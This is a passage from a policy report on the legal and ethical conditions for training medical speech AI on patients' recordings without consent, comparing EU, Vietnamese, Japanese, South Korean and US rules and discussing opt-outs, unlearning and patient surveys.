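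The EDPB guidelines are a draft that was open for consultation until 25 June 2026, and they do not cover national laws on health data (Inside Privacy, *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research*, 2026). A clinic can therefore follow them and still break its own country's law.

### The European Health Data Space

From March 2029, the European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) will supply much of what Article 9(2)(j) requires. It sets up a common EU system for the secondary use of health data. Permitted purposes include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", as part of research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. Both companies and universities can apply for access to the data.

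A speech company would apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must designate. The company would have to explain what it wants to do, why it needs the data, and why anonymous data would not be enough. If the authority agrees, it issues a data permit and requests the data from the clinic, which has to provide them. The authority has three months to decide, the clinic has three months to deliver the data, and the authority has two more months to give the company access, so the process could take eight months even without extensions.

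The company would work on the data in a secure environment and could download only data that are not personal. A permit lasts up to ten years, renewable once for up to ten more. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. It may not use the data for advertising, or to make decisions that harm people, such as raising someone's insurance premium. If the company tries to re-identify a patient, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

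A permit does not require patients' consent. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but this does not affect permits already issued. If Anna Reiter opted out a week after the speech company got its permit, the company could keep using her recording for years. Member states may give public health bodies access to the data of people who have opted out, under strict conditions.

Member states can no longer add their own consent requirement for most data in this system, and the exceptions, such as genetic data and biobanks, do not include speech. The Irish rule would therefore not apply to recordings that researchers obtain through a permit. It could still apply to recordings that a hospital gives researchers directly, because the regulation leaves such arrangements in place.

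#### Whether the system covers recorded speech

The regulation lists 17 categories of data that clinics and other holders must make available, and recorded speech is not one of them. However, its introduction mentions "audios" as one of the formats in which holders can provide data, so a recording probably qualifies if it belongs to a listed category.

The clearest case is a consultation that a clinic keeps in the patient's electronic health record. If an ambient scribe deletes the audio after drafting the note, only the text can be shared. Speech tests from a research cohort could fall under a category that takes effect in March 2031, once the researchers have published their first results. Very small practices are exempt unless their country decides otherwise, so Dr Brandt's clinic might not have to provide anything.

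It is less clear how the authorities will treat doubtful cases. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026), from TEHDAS2, a joint project of European health agencies, addresses the categories and the limits on reuse, but such guidance does not bind courts.

Personal data must be pseudonymised before the company sees them, in a way that only the authority or a trusted third party can reverse. The authority might therefore have to disguise the speaker's voice, in case the company could identify the speaker by comparing it with a named recording.

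The company also needs to take the trained model out of the secure environment, which it can do only if the model contains no personal data. The EDPB advised in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Even with permission to train the model, the company could not sell it without showing that nobody could realistically extract information about the speakers from it.

Even with these difficulties, the regulation supports the argument for use without consent better than any precedent Le-Duc and colleagues cite, because a legislature expressly approved training medical AI on patients' data. It required that a public authority review each project and that patients be able to opt out. A team that posts recordings on the internet meets neither requirement.

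### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB still cited it as a proposal in April 2026, and nobody can rely on it until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

The Commission's text would define scientific research similarly to the EDPB's factors and would allow commercial aims. It would also exempt researchers from informing people individually when this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, even if they collected the data directly from those people. This would help a clinic with old tapes, though the clinic would have to publish information about the project instead.

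Two other changes concern AI. One would confirm that a developer can rely on legitimate interests to train a model, and people would have an unconditional right to object. The other would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in AI training, meant for data that a developer collects by accident. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data, and remove any it found unless this took disproportionate effort. A company that sets out to collect consultations with patients would struggle to rely on this exception, because it is seeking health data rather than avoiding it.

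Under the most disputed change, whether data count as personal would depend on who holds them. This follows one reading of the Court of Justice's ruling on the Banco Popular comments. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the change. For speech, it would mainly help developers that hold no named recordings.

### The legal claims of VietMed and MultiMed

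VietMed states in an appendix that Article 9 of the GDPR lets researchers publish personal data for research without consent. This is wrong as a general statement, because the article also requires a basis in a separate law, which the appendix does not identify.

The GDPR may well apply to VietMed. Le-Duc did the work for a bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, and a German health ministry project provided some of the funding. When an organisation in the EU is responsible for using personal data, the GDPR applies wherever the people described by the data live, so it could protect Vietnamese speakers. As a state university, RWTH follows the data protection law of North Rhine-Westphalia, so the paper would have needed to examine that law.

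MultiMed, by Le-Duc and colleagues, omits the claim about Article 9, although its dataset added German and French speakers. It relies instead on Vietnamese law, because the team hosted the data and did the research in Vietnam. It is uncertain whether the GDPR applies to the team. One member works at KU Leuven in Belgium, but that does not prove that the university was responsible for the data. The GDPR covers a team entirely outside the EU only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and it is debatable whether downloading old videos counts as monitoring. The GDPR would clearly cover a hospital in Lyon that trained a model on the dataset, whatever the law in Vietnam.

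#### A clause about registration

The main claim about Vietnamese law relies on a clause that both papers cite as Article 20, Section 4, of the "Personal Data Protection Act". In their translation, anyone processing data for research is "not required to register for processing sensitive personal data". Le-Duc concludes that researchers may freely publish such data without consent, and MultiMed draws a similar conclusion.

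If a government does not require researchers to register with it, that does not mean patients have consented, because consent has to come from the patient.

The citation is also doubtful. When VietMed came out in 2024, Vietnam's main data protection rules were in Decree 13 of 2023, and Article 20 of that decree concerns children's data. The clause appears to come from a 2021 draft, which would have made organisations register before using sensitive data. The government dropped that requirement from the final decree.

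The papers' account of their other main provision, Article 16, does match the decree. The article lets organisations refuse to delete data that they are using for research, but it applies only after someone has started using the data. The decree separately listed the situations in which nobody needed consent, such as emergencies and certain work by state agencies, and research was not on that list. The drafters had evidently considered research, since they made an exception for it in the deletion rule, so its absence from the consent list counts against the papers' reading.

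The remaining provisions help even less:

- An article of the medical treatment law tells practitioners to keep their knowledge up to date, including by publishing research. It does not address whose data they may publish.
- Another article of that law protects people who followed the rules when a "medical incident" occurs. That most naturally means a patient coming to harm during treatment.
- The cybersecurity law makes internet companies store certain data in Vietnam. It does not give researchers a right to copy the data.
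- Le-Duc writes that 137 countries "signed" the UN's data protection legislation. The link leads to a UN trade body's survey of national laws, which is not a treaty.

The papers' legal case for skipping consent is therefore very weak, though this does not show that the datasets harmed anyone or that a Vietnamese court would rule against the authors.

#### A better defence under European law

Le-Duc and colleagues could make a stronger argument from a different exception in Article 9, for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EDPB sets a high threshold, requiring that the person meant to make the information accessible to everyone and did something clear to bring this about. Taking part in an event that is broadcast online can be enough.

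This would cover many of the videos. A doctor who lectures on diabetes usually reveals nothing about her own health, so her talk may not need an exception. A patient who describes his illness in a television interview has probably made it public. The exception is harder to apply to someone filmed in distress in an emergency room. The EDPB treats a person's own posts as good evidence that they made the data public, and gives a photograph posted by a friend or relative as an example of data the person has not made public.

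According to the EDPB, a person who makes one piece of their health information public has not made the rest public. A man who talks on television about his diabetes has not disclosed the early signs of Parkinson's disease in his voice. Researchers who train a program to detect those signs would need another exception, even though anyone can watch the video.

The team would still need a lawful basis. In an EDPB example about public social media profiles, the researchers rely on legitimate interests, pseudonymise the data, inform people through the platform and let them object. The MultiMed team could have done much the same through the channels.

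### Vietnam since January 2026

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a full data protection statute in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute keeps consent as the general rule, with exceptions for matters such as urgent threats to life or health, states of emergency, the work of state agencies and agreements with the person concerned. Research is still not among them, though the statute allows for exceptions in other laws. It also specifically requires organisations to get consent to collect and use health information unless an exception applies.

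De-identified data are no longer personal data under the new law, but de-identification means changing or deleting information so that the result cannot identify a particular person or help to do so. This standard is hard to meet with a recording of an unaltered voice, especially when the original video is still online. A Vietnamese team building VietMed today would therefore do better to ask for consent or disguise the voices than to repeat the arguments in the appendix.

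### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both exempt some research from consent requirements. Japan's main exemption depends on who does the research, while South Korea's depends on what has been done to the data.

| | Vietnam | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception to consent for research | None in the data protection law itself | For academic institutions | For pseudonymised data |
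| Use by a company | Needs consent or another exception | Possible in joint research with an academic institution | Possible if the work is scientific research |
| Patient's chance to refuse | By withholding consent | Often, under research ethics guidelines | No general right to stop pseudonymisation |

#### Japan

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets universities and other academic institutions collect, use and share health data for academic research without consent, unless this would unjustly infringe someone's rights. This exemption covers university hospitals but usually not ordinary private hospitals. Private hospitals can use another exception if the data are especially necessary for improving public health and consent is difficult to obtain. National ethics guidelines also require committee review and, in many cases, that patients be notified and given a chance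 to refuse.

A company cannot use the academic exception by itself. It can analyse pseudonymised data for new purposes without consent if it already holds the originals, but it generally cannot share the pseudonymised data with anyone else. A scribe company could therefore reuse recordings that it holds in its own right, but not those it handles only on a hospital's behalf.

Japanese law is clearer than HIPAA about voiceprints. Its list of personal identifiers includes voice characteristics converted into data that a computer can use to recognise the speaker. An ordinary recording is not on the list, but it is still personal information if it can identify someone, for instance because the speaker gives her name. Organisations must delete the listed identifiers when they pseudonymise data, so they would have to remove a stored voiceprint even if they kept the recording.

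A separate Japanese law on medical data gives companies another way to obtain data from others. Hospitals can give patients' records to certified organisations after notifying the patients and letting them opt out. These organisations anonymise the records and supply them to researchers and companies. Since April 2024, they have also been able to supply pseudonymised records, which keep more detail, but only to government-certified users. Like the European system, this one relies on an opt-out and an approved intermediary, but Japanese hospitals can choose whether to take part.

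In January 2026, Japan's data protection regulator announced a plan to let organisations share data without consent if the recipient used it only to produce statistics, which would include some AI development. The plan would also expressly include hospitals in the academic exception. A speech recogniser could arguably count as statistics, because it stores patterns from many voices and is not meant to reveal anything about one speaker. The argument would be much weaker for a program that could imitate a patient's voice.

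#### South Korea

Since August 2020, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has allowed organisations to use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public archives. Its definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. A company that wants to train a speech recogniser therefore has a better case in South Korea than in Japan or Vietnam. If two organisations want to link their datasets, a designated agency must do the linking. Anyone who tries to identify people in pseudonymised data faces fines or criminal penalties.

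The company still has to pseudonymise the recordings, and the voice makes this difficult. The regulator extended its guidance to audio, video, images and free text in 2024. Under the Act, pseudonymised data must not identify anyone without additional information. Whether an unaltered voice meets this standard may depend, as in Europe, on who holds the file.

Developers have pressed for permission to use original data because blurring or disguising it can make training less effective. The regulator has allowed this in supervised trials, for example with street video for self-driving cars. Bills introduced in 2025 proposed a more general rule that would let developers train on original data, with the regulator's approval, if pseudonymised data were inadequate. This would be a considerable change for medical speech, because patients' recordings could be used without pseudonymisation as well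 as without consent.

South Korean patients have little power to stop an organisation from pseudonymising their data. Customers of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile phone company, asked it to stop pseudonymising their information for research. Two lower courts sided with them, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the right to have processing stopped does not cover pseudonymisation. On that reasoning, a patient would have trouble stopping a hospital from pseudonymising her recording for research, while under the European system she could opt out before the authority issued a permit.

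## Conditions for use without consent

European law lets researchers use health data without consent under certain conditions. American law sets very few conditions once a hospital has de-identified the data, and the hospital can sell them to almost anyone. Doctors, researchers and patients have proposed other conditions. To see how these conditions would work for speech, suppose that Dr Brandt's clinic wants to let a company train a speech recogniser on its archive of recorded visits, including Anna Reiter's, without asking the patients.

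### The American Medical Association's conditions

One set of conditions comes from *Research Handling of De-Identified Patient Data* (2024), a report by the ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA). The council thinks consent and de-identification both fail once a hospital sells its data. Patients can't give informed consent because nobody can tell them what later buyers will do with the data, and removing the identifiers that HIPAA lists doesn't guarantee anonymity.

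The council still supports the research. It treats de-identified records as a public good and thinks patients have some responsibility to let researchers use theirs. In return, everyone who obtains the data, including a company that buys it, should take on the medical profession's duty to protect the patient.

The AMA's delegates adopted the recommendations that year, and the American Medical Association's *Opinions of the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs* (2024) lists them as Opinion 3.3.4 of its code of ethics. Under that opinion, hospitals and other holders of patient data should:

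- tell patients how others may use their data, and that nobody can guarantee permanent anonymity;
- cover sharing, sale and resale with data use agreements;
- develop further oversight where none exists, such as independent ethics boards and audits that their contracts require;
- protect the data from attack, and plan in advance what to do after a breach.

The opinion also forbids anyone to re-identify patients without their express consent, except in rare cases for the sake of a patient's own health.

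These conditions are strongest on what happens after the data leave the hospital, which is where American law is weakest. They are weaker on patients' right to refuse. The AMA says that patients have a right to know how and why others use their data, but it does not ask hospitals to let them opt out of research on de-identified data. The opinion is only guidance for the medical profession, so a speech company does not have to follow it unless a hospital writes it into a contract. In June 2026, the AMA resolved to pursue federal regulation of AI scribes to protect the privacy of clinicians and patients, according to ISMA, the Indiana doctors' association that proposed the resolution.

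The table adds conditions from other sources.

| Condition | Who asks for it | Risk it answers | For the clinic's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | AMA, Declaration of Helsinki | Developers approve their own projects | A board decides whether the company needs real voices |
| Stated public purpose | European Health Data Space, England's Confidentiality Advisory Group | Speech recorded for care ends up in any product | The clinic names the product and its users |
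| Public notice | AMA, Finland's Biobank Act | Patients can't object to a use they haven't heard of | Staff tell patients before recording them |
| Opt-out | European Health Data Space, Finland's Biobank Act | The company trains on people who object | The clinic can find each speaker's files |
| Data minimisation | GDPR, US Common Rule | Unneeded details identify people | The clinic cuts relatives' speech and limits the minutes per patient |
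| Controlled access | Inoue and Viberg Johansson | Copies spread | The company trains on the clinic's secure system |
| Ban on re-identification and voice cloning | AMA, for re-identification only | Someone names or imitates a speaker | The contract covers both |
| Limits on resale | AMA | A later owner ignores the terms | The terms cover trained models as well as audio |
| Share in the benefits | Many patients in surveys | Patients supply the speech and others gain | Public hospitals get a lower price |
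| Accountability for breaches | AMA, European Health Data Space | Nobody answers for a leak | The contract sets penalties |

### Review, purpose and minimisation

The AMA's council admits that ethics boards in industry often have conflicts of interest or lack the power to enforce their recommendations. A board for the clinic's archive would need the power to refuse the project, and its members should take no money from the company. They should also judge the product's purpose, because a board that looked only at privacy might approve a program that helps insurers catch people who exaggerate their disabilities.

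A stated purpose helps only if it excludes some uses. "Improving healthcare" would allow almost any product. "Training a recogniser to transcribe German consultations with patients who slur their words, for use in hospitals" would exclude the insurer's program, and the company would have to go back to the board before training anything else.

A narrow purpose also limits the data the company needs. A speech recogniser needs audio and accurate transcripts, but probably not diagnoses. The clinic could also release less speech from each patient. A thousand hours can come from 2,000 people who talk for half an hour each, or from 20,000 who talk for three minutes each. The second set has more variety and gives an attacker less speech from each patient. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since 25 seconds of speech was often enough to pick out a speaker in tests by Dufour and colleagues.

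Bystanders' speech needs to be handled separately from the patient's. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* points out that asking everyone in the background of a recording for consent is not feasible, partly because the patient might have to reveal an illness to them. The clinic can instead cut their speech from the recording.

### The Five Safes

Many institutions that hold confidential data organise their controls using the Five Safes framework. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces it to a 2003 proposal at the UK's Office for National Statistics, which wanted to let academics analyse sensitive records. The framework consists of five questions, applied here to the clinic's archive.

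1. Safe projects: is this an appropriate use? The board would consider the company's purpose and what happens to the recordings afterwards.
2. Safe people: can the clinic trust the users? It would train the company's engineers in confidentiality and check who employs them.
3. Safe settings: does the place where people work prevent misuse? The engineers would use a system that blocks downloads and logs what they do.
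4. Safe data: is the level of detail right? The clinic would remove names, and perhaps disguise voices.
5. Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything about a patient? Someone would check every file that leaves, including the trained model.

Green and Ritchie treat each answer as a point on a scale, so strong controls in one place can make up for weak ones elsewhere. If the clinic posted its recordings online, it would have no control over the users, and all the protection would have to come from altering the audio. If engineers worked inside a locked system, the clinic could leave much more detail in the recordings. This suits speech, because a voice disguised well enough to post online may be of little use for training. Bridge2AI-Voice already sets stricter access rules for audio than for measurements made from it.

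Security can't make up for a bad purpose, however. Green and Ritchie cite some researchers who hold that if nobody can show an ethical basis for the project, the other four questions don't matter.

*Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that the Five Safes framework can't determine whether a release of data is safe. It calls for the rigour expected in cryptography and warns that the five labels could create false confidence. Green and Ritchie reply that such critics mistake a scale for an absolute standard. They also doubt that anyone can measure the risk objectively, because every estimate depends on guesses about the attacker. But they concede that people can use the framework badly, and call one British government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

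The board should ask for tests of whether an attacker could re-identify speakers from their voices, because otherwise it would be relying on the company's word. The error rates depend on the kind of attacker the researchers assume, so the board should treat them as evidence and not approve the use just because they meet a set threshold.

The fifth question is the hardest for AI, because a trained model is harder to check than a table. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports that secure research centres had no mature process for checking models and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate. A checker who sees nothing revealing in a model still knows very little about whether it is safe. The problem remained when *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification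 models* (2025) described researchers who could train models inside such centres but not take them out.

Green and Ritchie mention an extensive review that concluded the framework can accommodate AI models. For the clinic, that would mean paying an independent team to attack the recogniser before it leaves, for instance by trying to work out whose recordings the company used to train it.

### Bans on identification, cloning and resale

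A ban on re-identification protects patients when technical measures fail to hide who they are. Green and Ritchie note that the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, to try to re-identify people in de-identified data. For speech, the clinic's contract should forbid the company from comparing the recordings with named voices from elsewhere. The contract would need an exception for people who test whether the disguise works, because they have to try to identify the speakers.

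The AMA's exception for a patient's health could also apply. If an engineer noticed signs of a serious disease in file P-0417, the company could give the clinic the file number, and the clinic could identify the patient as Anna Reiter without revealing her name to the company.

The contract needs a separate term on voice cloning, because a company can copy a voice without knowing whose it is. If the company sold Anna Reiter's voice to a telephone service as "friendly older woman", it would not have re-identified her, but many people in Lindach might recognise her. The term could forbid any output that resembles a particular speaker in the archive. A ban on all synthetic speech would go too far, because synthetic voices help people who have lost their own, and some programs use them to hide patients' identities.

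I-MED's contract barred its partner from passing on patients' scans. The AMA's council would allow resale, but it wants contracts to require that each resale go to an ethics board. Contracts for speech should also cover what happens if the company goes bankrupt or another firm buys it. They have to cover models too, because otherwise the company could keep the recordings to itself and sell anyone a model trained on them.

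### Notice that people see

The AMA's council suggests that hospitals build a notice into patient registration. This would reach nearly everyone, but patients often have several other forms to fill in at the time, and many will sign without reading. Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports a Patients Association survey with 243 responses, in which 71% said it was very important to tell patients when AI is used in their care. About half believed AI had been used in their own care, but only 10% said anyone had clearly informed them.

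When few patients see the notice, a low opt-out rate makes the training look more widely accepted than it is. Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients would object to the training, but only 30% of patients notice the poster announcing it. About 60 people opt out, and the company trains on the speech of the other 140 who would have objected. The clinic can truthfully report that 94% of its patients did not opt out, even though 20% would object.

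How a clinic describes an AI scribe also affects whether patients agree to it. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience of AI scribes. After reading a brief description of the scribe, 84 agreed to it. When a longer version described the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved, 57 did. The patients were mostly young graduates recruited through an app, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But a clinic that doesn't tell patients about the company's role can't assume they would have agreed to it.

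An effective notice would reach patients before the recording, in a language they understand. It would name the company, the product and the main risks, and let people refuse in one step, such as telling the receptionist. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports that UK focus groups preferred frank statements about uncertainty to reassurance alone, and recommends letting people choose how much detail they receive.

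The clinic should also test whether the notice works. It could phone 100 patients one week after their visits and ask whether they know that a company may train AI on the recordings, and how to refuse. If only ten know, the clinic should improve the notice before it releases anything.

For old recordings, the clinic could write to patients at their last known addresses and advertise locally. British researchers planning to train a model on stroke patients' records first publicised their opt-out mainly in hospitals and on social media. People they consulted pointed out that this would miss those who rarely used either, so the team put up posters in supermarkets, doctors' surgeries and post offices (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025, *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*).

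### Opting out before training

An opt-out works best when it is applied before the records are de-identified, because afterwards nobody could tell which ones to remove. In the stroke project, a member of the care team checks patients against the National Data Opt-Out, removes the records of those who have opted out, de-identifies the rest and passes them to the researchers.

Patients may also change their minds after the company has the files. If the clinic has kept its list matching names to file numbers, Anna Reiter can ask Dr Brandt's receptionist, who finds her number, P-0417, and tells the company to delete that file. The company doesn't learn her name, but the clinic has to keep a list that could leak.

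If the clinic has destroyed the list, Anna Reiter's voice is the only remaining link to her recordings. She could record a few sentences and ask the company to search for a match. It would have to break the ban on re-identification to honour her request, and the search might fail if the company had disguised her voice.

The clinic could let patients withdraw without keeping a list that links codes to names. It would give each patient a card with a random code and attach the same code to the recording. The company would delete a recording when anyone sent it the matching code. Patients who lost their cards couldn't withdraw, so the clinic would have to choose between that problem and the security risk of keeping a list.

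### Opting out after training

Deleting P-0417 does not change a recogniser the company has already trained. To prevent future uses, the company also has to delete the transcripts, backups, voiceprints and any altered copies the developers made to get more training data.

As with Foresight, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without her file, but retraining is expensive, so the company would probably hold removal requests until it trains the next version. Hospitals may keep using the old version for years.

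Machine unlearning is a group of methods for removing a person's influence from a model with less computation than full retraining. In one method, developers plan for withdrawals from the start by dividing the speakers into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If Anna Reiter withdraws, they retrain only her group's model without her recording, so the result contains nothing from it.

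The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If 20 patients from random groups withdraw, they will affect about 13 of the 20 models on average. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the speakers, which could make the system worse at rare kinds of speech.

Other methods, such as the speaker-level unlearning mentioned earlier, adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if the developers had never used the recording. These methods take less computation but are harder to verify. An auditor can test whether the company trained on Anna Reiter's voice, but if one test finds no trace of it, another still might. If she was one of very few speakers with a certain kind of slurring, the adjustment may also make the recogniser less accurate for the others.

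No method works on copies of the recogniser that the company doesn't control. A hospital may have installed a copy on its own computers, and another developer may have built a new model from one. Inoue and Viberg Johansson accept that removing the influence of training data can be technically difficult.

The clinic should therefore promise only what the company can do. It could tell patients that the company will delete a recording within 30 days of a request, leave it out of the training data for later versions of the model and retire the current version by a stated date. A delay before training would also give patients the cooling-off period that the study of UK focus groups recommends. People who object on principle to helping the company may find a retirement date more useful than a technical claim that their recording no longer influences the model.

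### Harm to groups

An opt-out, like individual consent, does little for people who were never recorded but are affected by the trained model. Since 2017, Germany's migration office has used software to estimate from a short recording which Arabic dialect an asylum seeker speaks. A developer could train a similar program on recordings of a clinic's Arabic-speaking patients, even with their names removed and their voices disguised, as long as their accents remained. The program could then misclassify asylum seekers who had never visited the clinic and so had no recordings to withdraw.

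People with a stigmatised illness face a similar problem. A company could use recordings from a depression clinic to build software that screens job applicants' voices. The software might flag former patients, even those who had opted out.

The board can reduce this risk by forbidding uses such as decisions about immigration, insurance or employment. It can also require the company to publish the speech recogniser's error rates for each dialect and illness, because a recogniser that works poorly for a group can also harm that group.

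Members of the group could also help decide. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a speech recogniser for the Māori language from volunteers' recordings, and controls the data on the community's behalf. This arrangement is harder to copy when a group has no representative. A charity may represent people with Parkinson's reasonably well, but people with a rural accent have no such organisation. Members also disagree, and some may care more about having a recogniser that works for their speech than about its possible misuse.

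### Sharing benefits and paying for breaches

Patients could receive money, but the sums would often be small. If the company paid the clinic €500,000 for 50,000 consultations, that would come to €10 per consultation, before the cost of sending the money. The clinic would also have to keep the list of names to know whom to pay.

A better return might be a low price for public hospitals, or a commitment to make the recogniser work for the dialects in the archive. Either would benefit patients who can't be identified. But if the clinic itself gets free software, it has a reason to overlook problems with the project, so the independent board should see the terms.

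After a breach, someone has to tell the patients, and the AMA wants hospitals to plan for this in advance. The plan should say who would contact patients and how, since a clinic can't write to patients it can no longer link to the recordings. Patients may also need to warn their banks that someone could imitate their voices.

The contract could set a payment for each leaked recording, as California's medical confidentiality law does for negligent releases, so that patients wouldn't have to prove harm. Regulators can go further and make a company delete its models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo storage company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A company that might lose its speech recogniser has more reason to obey the contract than one that would only have to return the audio.

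### What patients say they want

*The use of personal health information outside the circle of care* (Tosoni, Voruganti and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 222 patients in cancer clinics at a Toronto hospital. Patients were asked how comfortable they were "with providing consent" for various organisations to receive their information or samples. Their comfort depended heavily on which organisation would receive them.

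| Recipient | Comfortable or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Researchers at their own hospital | 83% |
| Companies working with the hospital on research | 50% |
| Companies working without the hospital | 32% |
| For-profit businesses, "e.g. drug or insurance companies such as Pfizer" | 27% |

The last question mentioned insurers, which may have put people off, so it is a poor guide to what they would think of a transcription company. All four questions also assumed that someone would ask for consent. Overall, 56% preferred broad consent and 38% wanted to decide study by study. 61% wanted to be able to track who used their information. Patients under 50 leaned towards deciding study by study, but there were only 38 of them.

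More recent surveys ask about AI directly. In *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, published in December 2025, about 65% of respondents were comfortable with AI using their health data with consent, but about 53% were uncomfortable with it using de-identified data without consent.

*Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 199 Americans, about half of them Black. Of these, 64% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, 91% wanted to be notified, and 83% thought they should be compensated. The survey recruited through an academic medical centre and a research database, so it may under-represent people who distrust medicine.

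De-identification seems to reassure only some people. In a March 2026 survey of 2,093 UK adults, King's College London found that 41% of men and 24% of women were comfortable with their NHS data being used to train AI if the data could identify them. If it could not, the figures rose to 49% and 32%.

Other British results are much more favourable. The Independent reported that in a Health Foundation poll of 7,200 people, 75% supported sharing some of their health data to help AI in the NHS. In the stroke project's online survey, 60 of 61 people answered yes to "do you believe it is appropriate to use NHS data in this way?" The respondents had read the team's own account of the project, and most had some experience of stroke, so they were probably more sympathetic than the general public.

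The type of detail may explain part of the difference. Understanding Patient Data, a British organisation, finds that people support specific examples of data use more than the general idea. In the New York survey, however, more detail reduced agreement. The stroke project's description included a clear medical benefit, while the longer description of the scribe covered storage and companies. Of the 103 patients surveyed in New York, 61 did not want the scribe's maker to have their data at all.

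Surveys about AI scribes mostly cover their use in consultations, not training. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) found that respondents preferred doctors to ask for consent before using one. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed 54 patients at an English fracture clinic. Twenty-eight wanted to be told about a scribe, 13 didn't mind and 13 would rather not be told. A short notice with more detail on request would suit most of them.

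### Whether the conditions make research unworkable

The board, the secure system, the letters and the audits all cost money, and a large company can afford them more easily than a university team with one engineer. Strict conditions could therefore leave work on medical speech to the largest firms and push other teams into the insecure shortcuts that Inoue and Viberg Johansson describe.

An opt-out can also bring back consent bias. Healthcare Management's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* reports that 16% of people in the highest social group were unhappy for any of their health data to be used for AI, compared with 39% in the lowest. If everyone who was unhappy opted out, the recogniser would be trained on less speech from the poorest patients, whose speech may already be harder for it to recognise.

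Inoue and Viberg Johansson reply that the conditions should depend on the risk. They would give routine, low-risk projects a quick review and access to existing secure systems, and reserve closer oversight for riskier uses, which may include model training. If the clinic only wanted to test a finished recogniser on its own computers, it would need only a notice, an opt-out and a short review. A company that wanted to train a product for sale would have to meet all the conditions. If it wanted to post the audio online, it should ask for consent, because no contract could control what strangers did with the recordings.

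The stroke project suggests that some of the conditions are practical. It covers the records of 118,736 people, lets them opt out, and has an oversight committee of six patients and members of the public who meet by video every six months. But its researchers work with records rather than voice recordings, and some of the people they consulted objected to sharing the data with companies.

The clinic can reduce bias by recruiting and paying volunteers from groups in which many people opt out. But a company that can't name a public purpose or won't let anyone test its model should stop its project, even if it considers the conditions unworkable.

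The conditions also reduce the effort saved by not asking for consent. A clinic that has to notify every patient, record who refuses and keep a way to delete each file is already doing most of what asking would require, so it might as well ask patients who have appointments next month.
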